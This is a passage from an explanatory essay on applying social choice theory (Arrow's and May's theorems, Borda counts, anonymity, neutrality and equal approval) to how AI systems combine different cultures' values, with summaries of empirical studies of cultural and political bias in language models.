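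Arrow's theorem still applies under the narrower condition. Suppose the three cultures agree on all the facts and differ only in their values. They can still rank the answers in any order, so a rule must still handle every profile, and the same proof works. The objection does give developers a reason to find out why cultures agree. For example, a developer could show people the figures on emigration before asking for their rankings, and see whether the cultures still agree. That seems better than overruling all three cultures based on the developer's own beliefs, which may also be wrong.

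### Dominance without dictatorship

Arrow's dictator has to prevail in every possible profile of preferences. People who complain that AI systems impose one culture's values usually mean something weaker, which we can call dominance. A culture is dominant in this sense if the systems' answers resemble its current views more than they resemble other cultures' views.

A researcher who surveys the three cultures and then tests a model observes only one profile. If the model ranks the answers ABC, as culture 1 does, the developer may have copied culture 1's ranking, fixed the ranking ABC in advance, or used a rule that happens to favour culture 1 in this profile. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher would have to change the cultures' rankings, for instance by reversing culture 1's comparisons in the training data, and retrain the model.

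Evidence can rule out a dictator more easily than establish one. If the rule ranks B above A even once when culture 1 strictly prefers A to B, culture 1 is not a dictator.

Non-dictatorship is a weak condition, however. Consider a rule that copies culture 1's ranking unless cultures 2 and 3 both submit CBA, in which case the result is CBA. Culture 1 is not a dictator, because the other two can overrule it. Yet if no culture submits ties, the group's ranking matches culture 1's in 211 of the 216 possible profiles. The rule also satisfies Pareto efficiency. It fails independence, as Arrow's theorem implies, but a developer who checked only non-dictatorship and Pareto efficiency would find nothing wrong.

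A developer can also avoid having a dictator by using a fixed ranking that ignores everyone's preferences. Bachmann and colleagues remark that many AI systems cannot take in the public's preferences, and that this may be an even more extreme form of dictatorship. The developer controls such a system, but the paper's model deliberately leaves the developer out of the list of voters.

### Equal treatment and explicit weights

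Anonymity, the equal treatment of voters, is a stronger requirement than non-dictatorship. It rules out dictators because if culture 1 were a dictator, equal treatment would make culture 2 a dictator as well, and they can't both prevail when they disagree. It also excludes the rule that favours culture 1 in 211 profiles.

But a rule that ignores all voters equally is still anonymous, as Bachmann and colleagues point out. An anonymous rule can also make the same culture lose every time. Under majority voting, which treats all cultures alike, this happens to culture 3 if cultures 1 and 2 agree on every question and culture 3 disagrees.

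Bachmann and colleagues want a requirement that gives every stakeholder a real influence. As a first step, they suggest participation, the condition that nobody gets a worse result by stating their preferences than by abstaining. Some ordinary voting rules fail it. In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters, nine people rank B first, then C, then A, and instant runoff chooses A, their last choice. If four of the nine had abstained, B would have had the fewest first-place votes and been eliminated, and C, their second choice, would have beaten A by 11 to 8.

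Anonymity may also be too strict. It rules out weighting countries by population or giving extra say to people whom a system affects more. A developer who wants influence to be unequal can assign explicit weights, which others can inspect and criticise.

The effect of a weight depends on the rule. Suppose culture 1 has a weight of 3 and the other two have a weight of 1 each. Under weighted majority voting, culture 1 has three of the five votes on every pair, so it is a dictator. Under a weighted Borda count it can be outvoted. If culture 1 ranks the answers ABC and the others rank them BCA, B beats A by seven points to six.

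The most obvious choice is between giving each culture equal weight and giving each person equal weight. Equal weight for cultures favours members of small cultures, as the US Senate favours small states. Weighting each culture by its population can create a dictator, even though it seems to treat people equally. If culture 1 has 55% of the people and casts all its weight together, it wins every pairwise majority vote. A preference held by 51% of its members, or 28% of everyone, would be enough to determine the result. Counting each person's own ranking avoids this, but it makes individuals the voters instead of cultures.

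One compromise, proposed by the British scientist Lionel Penrose in 1946, is to make weights proportional to the square root of population. If people vote independently and are equally likely to support either side, this gives everyone roughly the same chance of affecting the outcome, whatever the size of their country. A culture of two hundred million would have ten times the weight of a culture of two million, instead of a hundred times. But people who share a culture don't vote independently, which weakens the case for this formula. Bachmann and colleagues think the public should help choose the weights, for example through a council advised by experts.

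### Testing models in different languages

Researchers have tried to measure how closely AI models' answers resemble the views of different cultures, mostly by comparing the answers with international survey results. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023) proposed a test in which researchers ask a model survey questions in a language other than English. The model shows cultural dominance if its answers are closer to those of English speakers than to those of people in that language's culture.

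Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, ran a similar test in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese on six models: three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They asked each model to imagine surveying people about a topic and write the replies. They compared the share of imagined replies in favour with the share of real respondents in favour in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They counted a model as biased towards the United States if its answers matched American opinion better than opinion in the countries where people natively speak the language.

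All six models showed this bias in English, five did in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Greater skill in a language didn't reliably bring a model closer to its speakers' values. It did for the Gemma models in all four languages, but for OpenAI's models only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled OpenAI models were further away. When the researchers asked about the same topics in different words, the models' answers agreed with each other less than repeated samples of real survey respondents do.

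Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, covered far more languages but only one model, GPT-4o mini. They asked it to rate 13 actions, such as divorce, euthanasia and taking bribes, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). They used the wording and languages of the national surveys and asked each question ten times per language. The model's answers differed between languages, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

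The differences between Western and other countries were smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys, mainly on abortion, divorce, homosexuality, euthanasia and casual sex, but on political violence the model's answers varied more than people's did. Some of the narrowing comes from using language to represent a country. For instance, Spain and Mexico get nearly the same answers, and Nigeria comes closer to Great Britain because more than half of the Nigerian interviews were in English.

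A more recent study, *Clash of Languages* (2026), measured which position models treat as politically neutral on 14 topics in 16 languages. This position changed with the language, but a difference between two languages on one topic could shrink or reverse on another. This is a reason not to assume that each language has its own slant.

### Testing models with dilemmas and requests for advice

Other studies have models choose between answers to a practical question, which is closer to the running example. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) contains 2,182 dilemmas about topics such as family, work and education. Each has ten possible answers, one for each of ten groups of countries, without labels identifying the groups. Rahman and Salam asked 17 models to choose an answer and explain why.

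Every model chose the Nordic answer most often. They did so 20.2% of the time on average, twice the rate expected from random choice, with individual models ranging from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In family dilemmas, the average was 23.9%. The models chose Eastern European answers only 5.6% of the time and Middle Eastern and North African answers 5.8%.

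This illustrates dominance without dictatorship. If the Nordic answers are what Nordic people would want most, a Nordic dictator would get them every time, but the models chose something else in about four cases out of five. However, the answers may not represent these cultures. OpenAI's o3 model wrote them from numerical descriptions of each group's values, and only one person checked them. All the prompts were in English.

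*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) studies models that Anthropic trains to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. The main model, Claude Sonnet 4, answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey on which countries disagree strongly. Its answers correlated most closely with average opinion in Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th (0.77), and Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28) were near the bottom. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave very similar answers.

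On 31 of the 47 items with enough data, Claude Sonnet 4's answers lay outside the range of the 90 countries' averages. For example, it always gave 10 out of 10 when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, while the highest national average was 9.02. If each country prefers answers closer to its own average, all 90 would prefer 9 to 10, and Pareto efficiency among countries would rule out the model's answer. Pareto efficiency among people would allow it, because an average above 9 is possible only if some people answered 10. Comparing the model with national averages also makes it look more extreme than it is, because averages rarely reach the end of a scale. Any person who answered 10 would be outside the range too.

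Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay, and had some of the users mention which of 12 countries they were writing from. Claude Sonnet 4 itself rated the values that each piece of advice implied, and a person who checked 40 of these ratings largely agreed with them. Naming a country made almost no difference. The rating stayed the same in three quarters of the comparisons, and when it changed, it moved towards the country's own values 60% of the time.

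These results don't show that the constitution caused the pattern, because the study didn't include a similar model trained without one. Pourdavood accepts that the rest of the training may have contributed. The results may also be out of date, since the principles that the study links to the survey questions come from Anthropic's first constitution. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes that document as a set of short, rigid rules, whereas the current one explains its reasons and relies more on the model's judgement.

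### Results for newer models

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas, including one about an eldest child who might move abroad and one about a conflict between a career and parents' wishes. The users came from ten countries. Two other AI models scored the 840 replies from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first).

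The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same country. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers. The advice leaned clearly individualist in eight of the ten dilemmas, including both of those about parents. When users wanted to challenge a manager, however, the models recommended more deference than expected from the survey answers.

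The size of these gaps is uncertain, because Jeripity Venkata had to compare advice with answers to only loosely related survey questions. The benchmark for the eldest child's dilemma, for instance, was a question about obedience. The two AI judges also agreed only moderately. Unlike in Pourdavood's study, the models gave less individualist advice when users named their country. Using the local language as well made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more so, but didn't significantly change GPT-5.4's.

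Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, tested whether models can reproduce the disagreements between cultures when told to play them. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, answer 223 survey questions as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and measured how far apart the five sets of answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. The most common answers of real people in these countries scored 44.07. No model reached that score, though Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 36.12. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28.44 and GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, less than the older GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini.

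How closely a model's answers matched each country's was almost unrelated to how much the model's answers differed from one another (correlation −0.12). A developer who used models to represent cultures could therefore get voters that each seem reasonably accurate but agree with one another too often. Pareto efficiency would then decide questions on which the real cultures disagree.

### Changing whose feedback a model learns from

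Most of these studies examine finished models, so they can't show how much influence any group had on them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came closer to testing influence by changing whose feedback the models were trained on. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers to gender-related questions, then trained separate copies of seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. The groups were demographic and political, such as women and men or liberals and conservatives, but the same method could be used for cultures.

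The choice of whose ratings to train on had small but measurable effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 points lower for toxicity on the paper's scale than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was similar, at 0.046. GPT-4o mini scored the answers, so its biases may have affected these results.

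The way the researchers handled disagreement between raters made a larger difference.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Training only on unanimous ratings is like acting only when everybody agrees. It had little effect, probably in part because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, which left little data to train on. Because the methods used different amounts of data, the table doesn't prove that disagreement is useful in itself. It does show that developers can weaken or strengthen the effect of the same people's views by choosing how to combine their ratings, without excluding anybody.

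### How stable the measurements are

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question whether survey tests measure a property of the models. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the number of an option instead of its text, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

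They also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model appeared to favour some nationalities when it had to choose between saving people from different countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison. When they instructed models to answer as people from a particular country, the models' answers differed more from real people's answers than the answers of people in different countries differed from one another.

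This is a serious problem for studies that locate a model near Germany or the United States from one questionnaire. Pourdavood found that Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer all five times to 40 of 47 questions, but that shows consistency only when the wording and format stay the same. Removing the instruction to answer as a survey respondent was a better test. Refusals rose from 15% to 44%, but the answers the model did give were almost the same.

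*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) partly answers the criticism. It tested 20 models with pairs of defensible options, varying the topic, the role the model was playing and, for some models, the language and the randomness of the output. A model's score could move by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models stayed broadly the same. Researchers can therefore be more confident when they rank models by how secular or individualist they are than when they claim that a model shares a particular country's values.

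Studies using different questions and methods have found that various models lean towards Western or Northern European values, so this broad finding is more secure than any single estimate. The lean doesn't appear in every language or topic, and a model's exact position, or its distance from a given culture, depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

### Measuring conditions by degree

A rule either meets Arrow's conditions or it doesn't. Bachmann and colleagues argue that this binary test is unsuitable for AI systems, which are complex and partly random, and propose counting how often a system violates a condition. To measure participation, for example, researchers could run a system with and without one stakeholder's stated preferences, repeat this for many questions and stakeholders, and count how often including a stakeholder's preferences led to a worse answer for that stakeholder.

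Pareto efficiency is harder to measure because nobody can compare an answer with every other answer a language model might have given. Bachmann and colleagues suggest comparing the system's answer that takes account of stakeholders' preferences with one that ignores them. If all the stakeholders prefer the second, consulting them has made things worse. This test would miss cases in which everyone would prefer some third answer.

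A developer could measure a culture's dominance in a similar way, by changing the cultures' preferences in the training data and recording how often the model's output matches culture 1's preference when the other two disagree. The score would depend on the choice of questions and preferences, so developers would need to agree on a standard set. But the score would reveal imbalances that a check for dictators misses. For example, the rule that follows culture 1's ranking unless cultures 2 and 3 both submit CBA passes that check, even though it reproduces culture 1's ranking in 98% of the profiles without ties.

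## What neutrality means and whether the three conditions conflict

In everyday speech, an AI system is more neutral when no culture dominates it. In social choice theory, "neutrality" means treating the options equally. Neutrality in this sense is compatible with Pareto efficiency and non-dictatorship, since the Borda count satisfies all three. Strong neutrality, which also requires independence, does conflict with the other two conditions.

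### Four meanings of the word

| Meaning | Requirement | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality between options | If two options swap names in every ranking, they swap places in the result | If every culture exchanges A and B in its ranking, the result exchanges them too |
| Strong neutrality | Any two pairs of options that divide the voters in the same way get the same verdict | If cultures 1 and 2 prefer both A and B to C, and culture 3 prefers C to both, then A and B must fare equally against C |
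| Anonymity | It makes no difference who holds which ranking | If cultures 1 and 2 exchange rankings, the result stays the same |
| Neutrality between conceptions of the good | An institution favours no particular view of what makes a life go well | The assistant doesn't assume that ambition matters more than duty to parents, or the reverse |

Neutrality between options does not protect a culture. A rule that always copies culture 1's ranking is neutral, because swapping A and B in every culture's ranking also swaps them in culture 1's, and therefore in the result. The rule is even strongly neutral. A rule that always ranks C above A above B treats all cultures alike but favours silence.

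The last meaning in the table comes from political philosophy. Many liberal philosophers think a state should not base its laws on one view of the good life, because its citizens hold many. They usually distinguish neutral reasons from neutral effects. A developer might have the assistant stay silent on family matters for reasons that people in all three cultures could accept, but culture 3 would still get its favourite answer and culture 1 its least favourite.

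Different arguments about AI rely on different meanings of neutrality. The complaint that a model favours Western values is about unequal treatment of cultures or of conceptions of the good, so a theorem about equal treatment of options doesn't support it. To argue that no rule can combine cultures' rankings without a dictator, a writer needs independence, either by itself or as part of strong neutrality. To argue that a developer can't choose one default answer without favouring some culture or some answer, a writer needs anonymity, neutrality between options and a ban on ties.

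### May's theorem

Neutrality between options is one of the three main conditions in May's theorem about votes between two options. The version given earlier left out ties and indifferent voters, but May allowed both. The other two conditions are anonymity and positive responsiveness, which means that if an option is winning or tied and one voter's preference shifts towards it, that option wins outright. May proved that majority voting, with a tie when both options get the same number of votes, is the only rule that satisfies all three.

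The proof starts with anonymity, which implies that only the number of voters on each side matters. Suppose that equally many voters prefer x and y, and the rest are indifferent. Swapping the names of x and y leaves these numbers unchanged, so by neutrality the result must be a tie. If the indifferent voters then come to prefer x one at a time, positive responsiveness implies that x wins after the first change and keeps winning after each later one. Every profile in which more voters prefer x than prefer y can be reached this way, so x wins in all of them.

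With only two options, ordinary and strong neutrality are equivalent. Independence holds automatically because voters have no third option to rank. This may be one reason people confuse the two conditions.

With three or more options, May's conditions no longer single out one rule, so theorists have to add more conditions. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) does this for minimax, which chooses the option whose worst pairwise defeat is the narrowest. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) does it for the Borda count, using a weakened form of independence.

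### The Borda count satisfies all three conditions

Suppose that culture 1 still ranks the answers A, B, C, but that cultures 2 and 3 both now rank them B, A, C.

| Culture | Ranking, best to worst | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The Borda count ranks B above A above C. We can check each condition in turn:

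- Pareto efficiency: all three cultures prefer A to C and B to C, and the result agrees both times.
- Non-dictatorship: culture 1 prefers A to B, but the result puts B above A, so culture 1 is not a dictator. If culture 1 exchanges rankings with culture 2 or culture 3, the totals stay the same, so neither of those is a dictator either.
- Neutrality: if A and B swap names in every ranking, A gets five points and B four, so they swap places in the result. This holds in every profile, because an option's points depend only on its positions in the rankings.

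The Borda count satisfies Pareto efficiency, non-dictatorship and neutrality, as well as unrestricted domain and social ordering, so all five conditions are compatible. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* similarly uses the Borda count to show that weak Pareto efficiency, anonymity and neutrality are compatible when representative consistency is not required.

Other rules also satisfy the conditions. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, list Copeland's rule, minimax and Kemeny's rule alongside the Borda count as ways of choosing winners that are efficient, anonymous and neutral. Maskin considers unrestricted domain, Pareto efficiency and non-dictatorship so undemanding that virtually every rule in use satisfies them. There are small exceptions, one of which Maskin mentions in a footnote. If every culture ranks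 the answers C, A, B, plurality voting ties A and B because no culture ranks either first, even though every culture prefers A to B.

### Strong neutrality brings the impossibility back

The Borda count is not strongly neutral. Suppose cultures 1 and 2 rank the answers A, B, C and culture 3 ranks them C, A, B. A gets five points, while B and C get two each. Cultures 1 and 2 prefer both A and B to C, and culture 3 prefers C to both. Although the cultures divide in the same way on A versus C as on B versus C, the Borda count ranks A above C but ties B with C.

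No rule for three cultures can satisfy strong neutrality, anonymity and Pareto efficiency and also give a complete and transitive ranking for every profile. The proof uses the fact that, under anonymity and strong neutrality, only the number of cultures on each side matters. Every two-to-one split must therefore get the same verdict, whichever cultures and answers are involved.

That verdict follows from the majority cycle, in which three cultures hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Two cultures prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

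- If the two always win, the result puts A above B, B above C and C above A, which is a cycle.
- If the one always wins, the result is the same cycle in reverse.
- The only remaining possibility is that every two-to-one split counts as a tie.

In the earlier profile, cultures 1 and 2 rank the answers ABC and culture 3 ranks them CAB. The cultures split two to one over A and C, and also over B and C, so A and B each tie with C. By transitivity, A ties with B. But all three cultures prefer A to B, so Pareto efficiency requires the result to put A above B, which contradicts the tie and completes the proof.

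Anonymity is more demanding than non-dictatorship, so this proof excludes fewer aggregation rules than Arrow's theorem does. But strong neutrality includes independence, so the general proof given earlier also applies, and it requires only non-dictatorship. Pareto efficiency, non-dictatorship and neutrality therefore conflict if "neutrality" means strong neutrality and the rule must always produce a proper ranking. Anyone who makes this claim has to defend independence, which isn't evident from the word "neutrality".

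Strong neutrality can also lead to an impossibility within a single profile, which matters because Ian Little objected to any requirement that results be consistent across profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, proved single-profile versions of Arrow's theorem in 1976. They replaced independence with the condition that if two pairs of options divide the voters in the same way within one profile, both pairs must get the same verdict.

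We can see how this works by putting the two profiles from the proof into one. Suppose that the cultures rank six answers:

- Culture 1: A, B, C, D, E, F
- Culture 2: B, C, A, D, E, F
- Culture 3: C, A, B, F, D, E

If every two-to-one split must get the same verdict, the cycle among A, B and C forces that verdict to be a tie. D and E then both tie with F, so they tie with each other, although all three cultures prefer D to E. A developer who refuses to compare profiles can therefore still face the impossibility if a single profile is varied enough. The developer can avoid it by rejecting the single-profile condition, which is open to the same objections as strong neutrality.

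### Choosing a single answer

The Borda count may return a tie, but an assistant has to give some answer. Requiring a single winner makes anonymity and neutrality much harder to combine. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives a proof with two voters and two options. Suppose that one culture prefers A to B, the other prefers B to A, and the rule chooses A. If we swap A and B in both rankings, neutrality requires the rule to choose B. But the swap only exchanges the two cultures' rankings, so anonymity requires the rule to choose A again.

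The majority cycle causes the same problem for three cultures. Renaming all three answers can turn each culture's ranking into another's, so an anonymous and neutral rule has to tie A, B and C rather than choose one. This holds whether or not the rule is Pareto efficient.

Whether the problem arises depends on the numbers of voters and options. Bubboloni and Gori cite a theorem that Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 for voters with strict rankings. With h voters and n options, an anonymous, neutral and Pareto-efficient rule that always chooses a single winner exists if and only if

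gcd(h, n!) = 1.

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor, and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The condition means that no prime factor of the number of voters is as small as the number of options, or smaller. Two cases show the difference:

- With three cultures and three answers, n! is 6, and the greatest common divisor of 3 and 6 is 3. No such rule exists.
- With five cultures and three answers, the greatest common divisor of 5 and 6 is 1. Such a rule exists.

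Five cultures avoid the problem because no renaming of the answers can leave their profile unchanged. Swapping A and B turns each of the six strict rankings into a different one, so the rankings form three pairs. The swap leaves a profile unchanged only if the two rankings in each pair are held by equal numbers of cultures, which requires an even number of cultures. Renaming all three answers, as in the majority cycle, arranges the rankings in two sets of three, so an unchanged profile would require a number of cultures divisible by three. Five is not divisible by two or three, so a developer can choose a winner for one version of a profile and rename it for the other five without contradiction. If it doesn't matter who holds which ranking, five cultures can hold 252 combinations of strict rankings. These fall into groups of six, so the developer has 42 such choices to make.

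The Borda count can still produce ties. If two cultures rank the answers ABC and the others rank them BCA, CAB and CBA, every answer gets five points. But Bubboloni and Gori prove that under Moulin's condition, the ties of any anonymous and neutral rule can be broken without losing either property. In this profile, for instance, the developer could eliminate B, which has one first place while A and C have two each, and then choose C because three of the five cultures prefer it to A.

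With four cultures and three answers, Pareto efficiency does make a difference. Suppose that two cultures rank the answers ABC and two rank them BAC. Swapping A and B leaves the profile unchanged, so neither can be the single winner. C could be, because the swap doesn't affect it, but every culture ranks C last. Xia reports another result of Moulin's, that anonymity, neutrality and a single winner are incompatible exactly when the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, each greater than 1. The divisors of 4 greater than 1 are 2 and 4, which can't add up to 3. So an anonymous and neutral rule with a single winner does exist for four cultures and three answers, but in this profile it has to choose C, which violates Pareto efficiency.

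This conflict depends on anonymity, which is not one of the original three conditions. A developer who needs only non-dictatorship can use the Borda count and break ties by following culture 1's ranking. This rule satisfies Pareto efficiency and neutrality, and it always gives a single winner if culture 1 has a strict ranking. Culture 1 is not a dictator, since it loses in the earlier example where the other two rank the answers BAC. But the tie-break gives culture 1 an advantage, and it gets its favourite answer in the majority cycle.

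The unfairness can be limited. Xia shows that any anonymous and neutral rule has a "most equitable" way of breaking ties, which preserves anonymity and neutrality in every profile where some way of breaking ties can. When three cultures strictly rank three answers, preserving both is impossible only in the majority cycles.

### Whether the options deserve equal treatment

Equal treatment is easier to justify for voters than for options, because voters are people, or represent people, who can complain if a rule discriminates against them. Facts about an option may also be good reasons to treat it differently from the others.

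The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates strong neutrality with two cases in which society can take a little money from Peter and give it to Paul. Peter is very rich and Paul is very poor in the first case, while Peter is poor and Paul is rich in the second. Each man prefers to have more for himself, so Paul favours the transfer both times and Peter opposes it. Strong neutrality requires the same verdict in both cases because the preferences follow the same pattern. Most people would say it matters whether the money goes from rich to poor or from poor to rich.

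Strong neutrality excludes any information about the options except how people rank them. Independence alone does not, because it allows different standards for different pairs of options.

Similar differences matter for an assistant. Suppose one possible answer would secretly tell the parents that their child is thinking of leaving. A developer may believe this violates the user's privacy whatever the cultures prefer, and remove that answer from the list before anyone votes. The developer may also think silence is a better default than either piece of advice, because bad advice can do lasting harm.

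Bubboloni and Gori divide the options into classes and require neutrality only within each class, so a rule can treat some options differently without giving up equal treatment altogether. Moulin's condition then uses the size of the largest class instead of the total number of options. If C has a class of its own, the largest class contains only A and B, and the greatest common divisor of 3 and 2! is 1. So three cultures can have an anonymous, Pareto-efficient rule that always chooses one answer and treats A and B alike.

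One such rule uses the Borda count and chooses C whenever it is tied for first place. If only A and B are tied for first, the rule follows the majority, which always exists with three cultures and strict rankings. In the majority cycle, this rule has the assistant stay silent. It treats the cultures alike in the formal sense, because any culture that ranked C first would benefit from the tie-break in the same way, although at present the culture that benefits is culture 3.

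A developer cannot avoid Arrow's theorem by favouring an option, however, because neutrality isn't one of its premises. A developer who favours silence but keeps all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship will still end up with a dictator.

### Maximum equal approval

When AI developers promise political neutrality, they usually mean that answers should treat opposing views fairly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), for example, describes training the model to treat opposing political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". This kind of fairness is closer to neutrality between conceptions of the good than to neutrality between options.

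Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that true political neutrality in AI is neither feasible nor always desirable, because people judge it subjectively and because training data, algorithms and interactions with users introduce biases. Their argument doesn't rely on Arrow's theorem, and a better voting rule wouldn't remove these obstacles. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, so they still want developers to approximate it. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) summarises eight techniques for doing so, some for single answers and others for whole systems or the range of systems available.

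Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard that researchers can test with surveys. When someone asks about a controversial topic, the system should give an answer that the same percentage of people on every side say fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. People can approve of an answer that represents their view fairly among others even if it isn't the answer they wanted. The idea resembles Wikipedia's policy of writing articles that all the main parties to a dispute can accept as accurate accounts of their views.

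Stray rejects two simpler standards. A system trained to leave people's opinions unchanged might hide good arguments or even lie to stop people from changing their minds. Requiring answers to be objective isn't enough either, because a writer can mislead people with true facts by leaving others out. Stray bases the case for equal approval on equal respect for the people who hold different views, and doesn't assume that the views themselves are equally good.

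Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made the definition precise and tested it in the United States. They first discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. From the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest difference in approval between the sides.

They took 200 questions about 20 political issues from Reddit, some neutral and some heated, and collected default answers from five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The main rating was agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Ratings of fairness and inclusion, which are closer to Stray's original question, correlated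 strongly with approval.

| Answer | Average approval on the more conservative side | Average approval on the more liberal side | Share of issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
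| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Grok's results show why the definition requires more than equal approval. The two sides approved of its default answers almost equally, but on 95% of the issues another answer scored higher with one side and no lower with the other.

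On average, people's approval was less than 10% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their own side, but it was 26% lower for conservatives on abortion and 14% lower for liberals on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to people who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". The average gap suggests that many people would accept a balanced assistant. But each participant saw only one answer per issue, so the study doesn't show what they would choose if a more partisan assistant were also available.

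How researchers measure balance can affect the result. Suppose only two answers are available. The first gets approval of 0.90 from one side and 0.60 from the other, and the second gets 0.55 and 0.62. Neither is better for both sides. A rule that minimises the difference in approval would choose the second answer, although this lowers one side's approval by 0.35 and raises the other's by only 0.02. A rule that maximises the less satisfied side's approval would choose the first. The two rules agree if the model can write enough intermediate answers to reach a point on the frontier where both sides approve equally. In the study, the alternative measures gave similar results.

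Maximum equal approval uses approval scores instead of rankings, so Arrow's theorem doesn't directly apply to it. But it treats all sides alike and all answers alike, so it can't break a symmetrical tie. Suppose each of the three cultures gives its favourite answer an approval of 0.8, its second choice 0.5 and its last choice 0.2. A, B and C then each get one score of 0.8, one of 0.5 and one of 0.2, so the three answers tie. A new answer could break the tie. If the assistant described how people in each culture might see the decision, and all three cultures gave that answer 0.6, it would have maximum equal approval.

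Somebody also has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray would give all significant groups equal standing whatever their size, but wouldn't include every fringe view, and which views to include may depend on the context. An answer about the shape of the earth doesn't normally need the best arguments for a flat earth, but it might if the user believes in one. The sides also change from issue to issue. Stray and colleagues found that Americans' views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the usual divide between liberals and conservatives. A fixed list of cultures could therefore be the wrong list of sides for many questions. Stray thinks it may be practical to survey only three to five groups on any one question, far fewer than the cultures represented among a popular assistant's users.

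## Independence of irrelevant alternatives and preference training

The Borda count violates only one of Arrow's conditions, independence, which requires that opinions about a third option C have no effect on how the group ranks A against B. Arrow's theorem is therefore a problem for developers only if this condition is worth insisting on. Preference training also violates independence, for much the same reason as the Borda count.

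### Decoys, false rankings and missing information

Suppose five cultures rank the answers to the message about the job abroad. Three rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by three to two, but the Borda count gives A six points, B seven and C two, so B comes first. If the developer removes C, A has three points and B two, so A comes first.

All five cultures rank B above C, yet C's presence decides whether A or B wins. B's supporters could exploit this by proposing an answer that everyone considers worse than B. Majority voting on each pair would rank A above B with or without C.

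False rankings can have the same effect as decoys. If two of the three cultures that favour A claim to rank the answers A, C, B, then A has six points, B five and C four, and A wins. Under a rule that satisfies independence, no culture can help A against B by misreporting where it ranks C.

Independence also saves work. To rank A against B, a developer only has to ask people about A and B. The Borda count requires each voter to rank every other option too, and a language model can write more answers than anyone could list.

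### Other options as evidence of how much people care

The main argument against independence is that a comparison between two options doesn't show how much is at stake for each person. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss an example by Pearce about five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x to y because x gives them 1,001 toys each and y gives them 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness, which y would cure and x would not. A majority vote would select x, but hardly anyone would choose x for the group.

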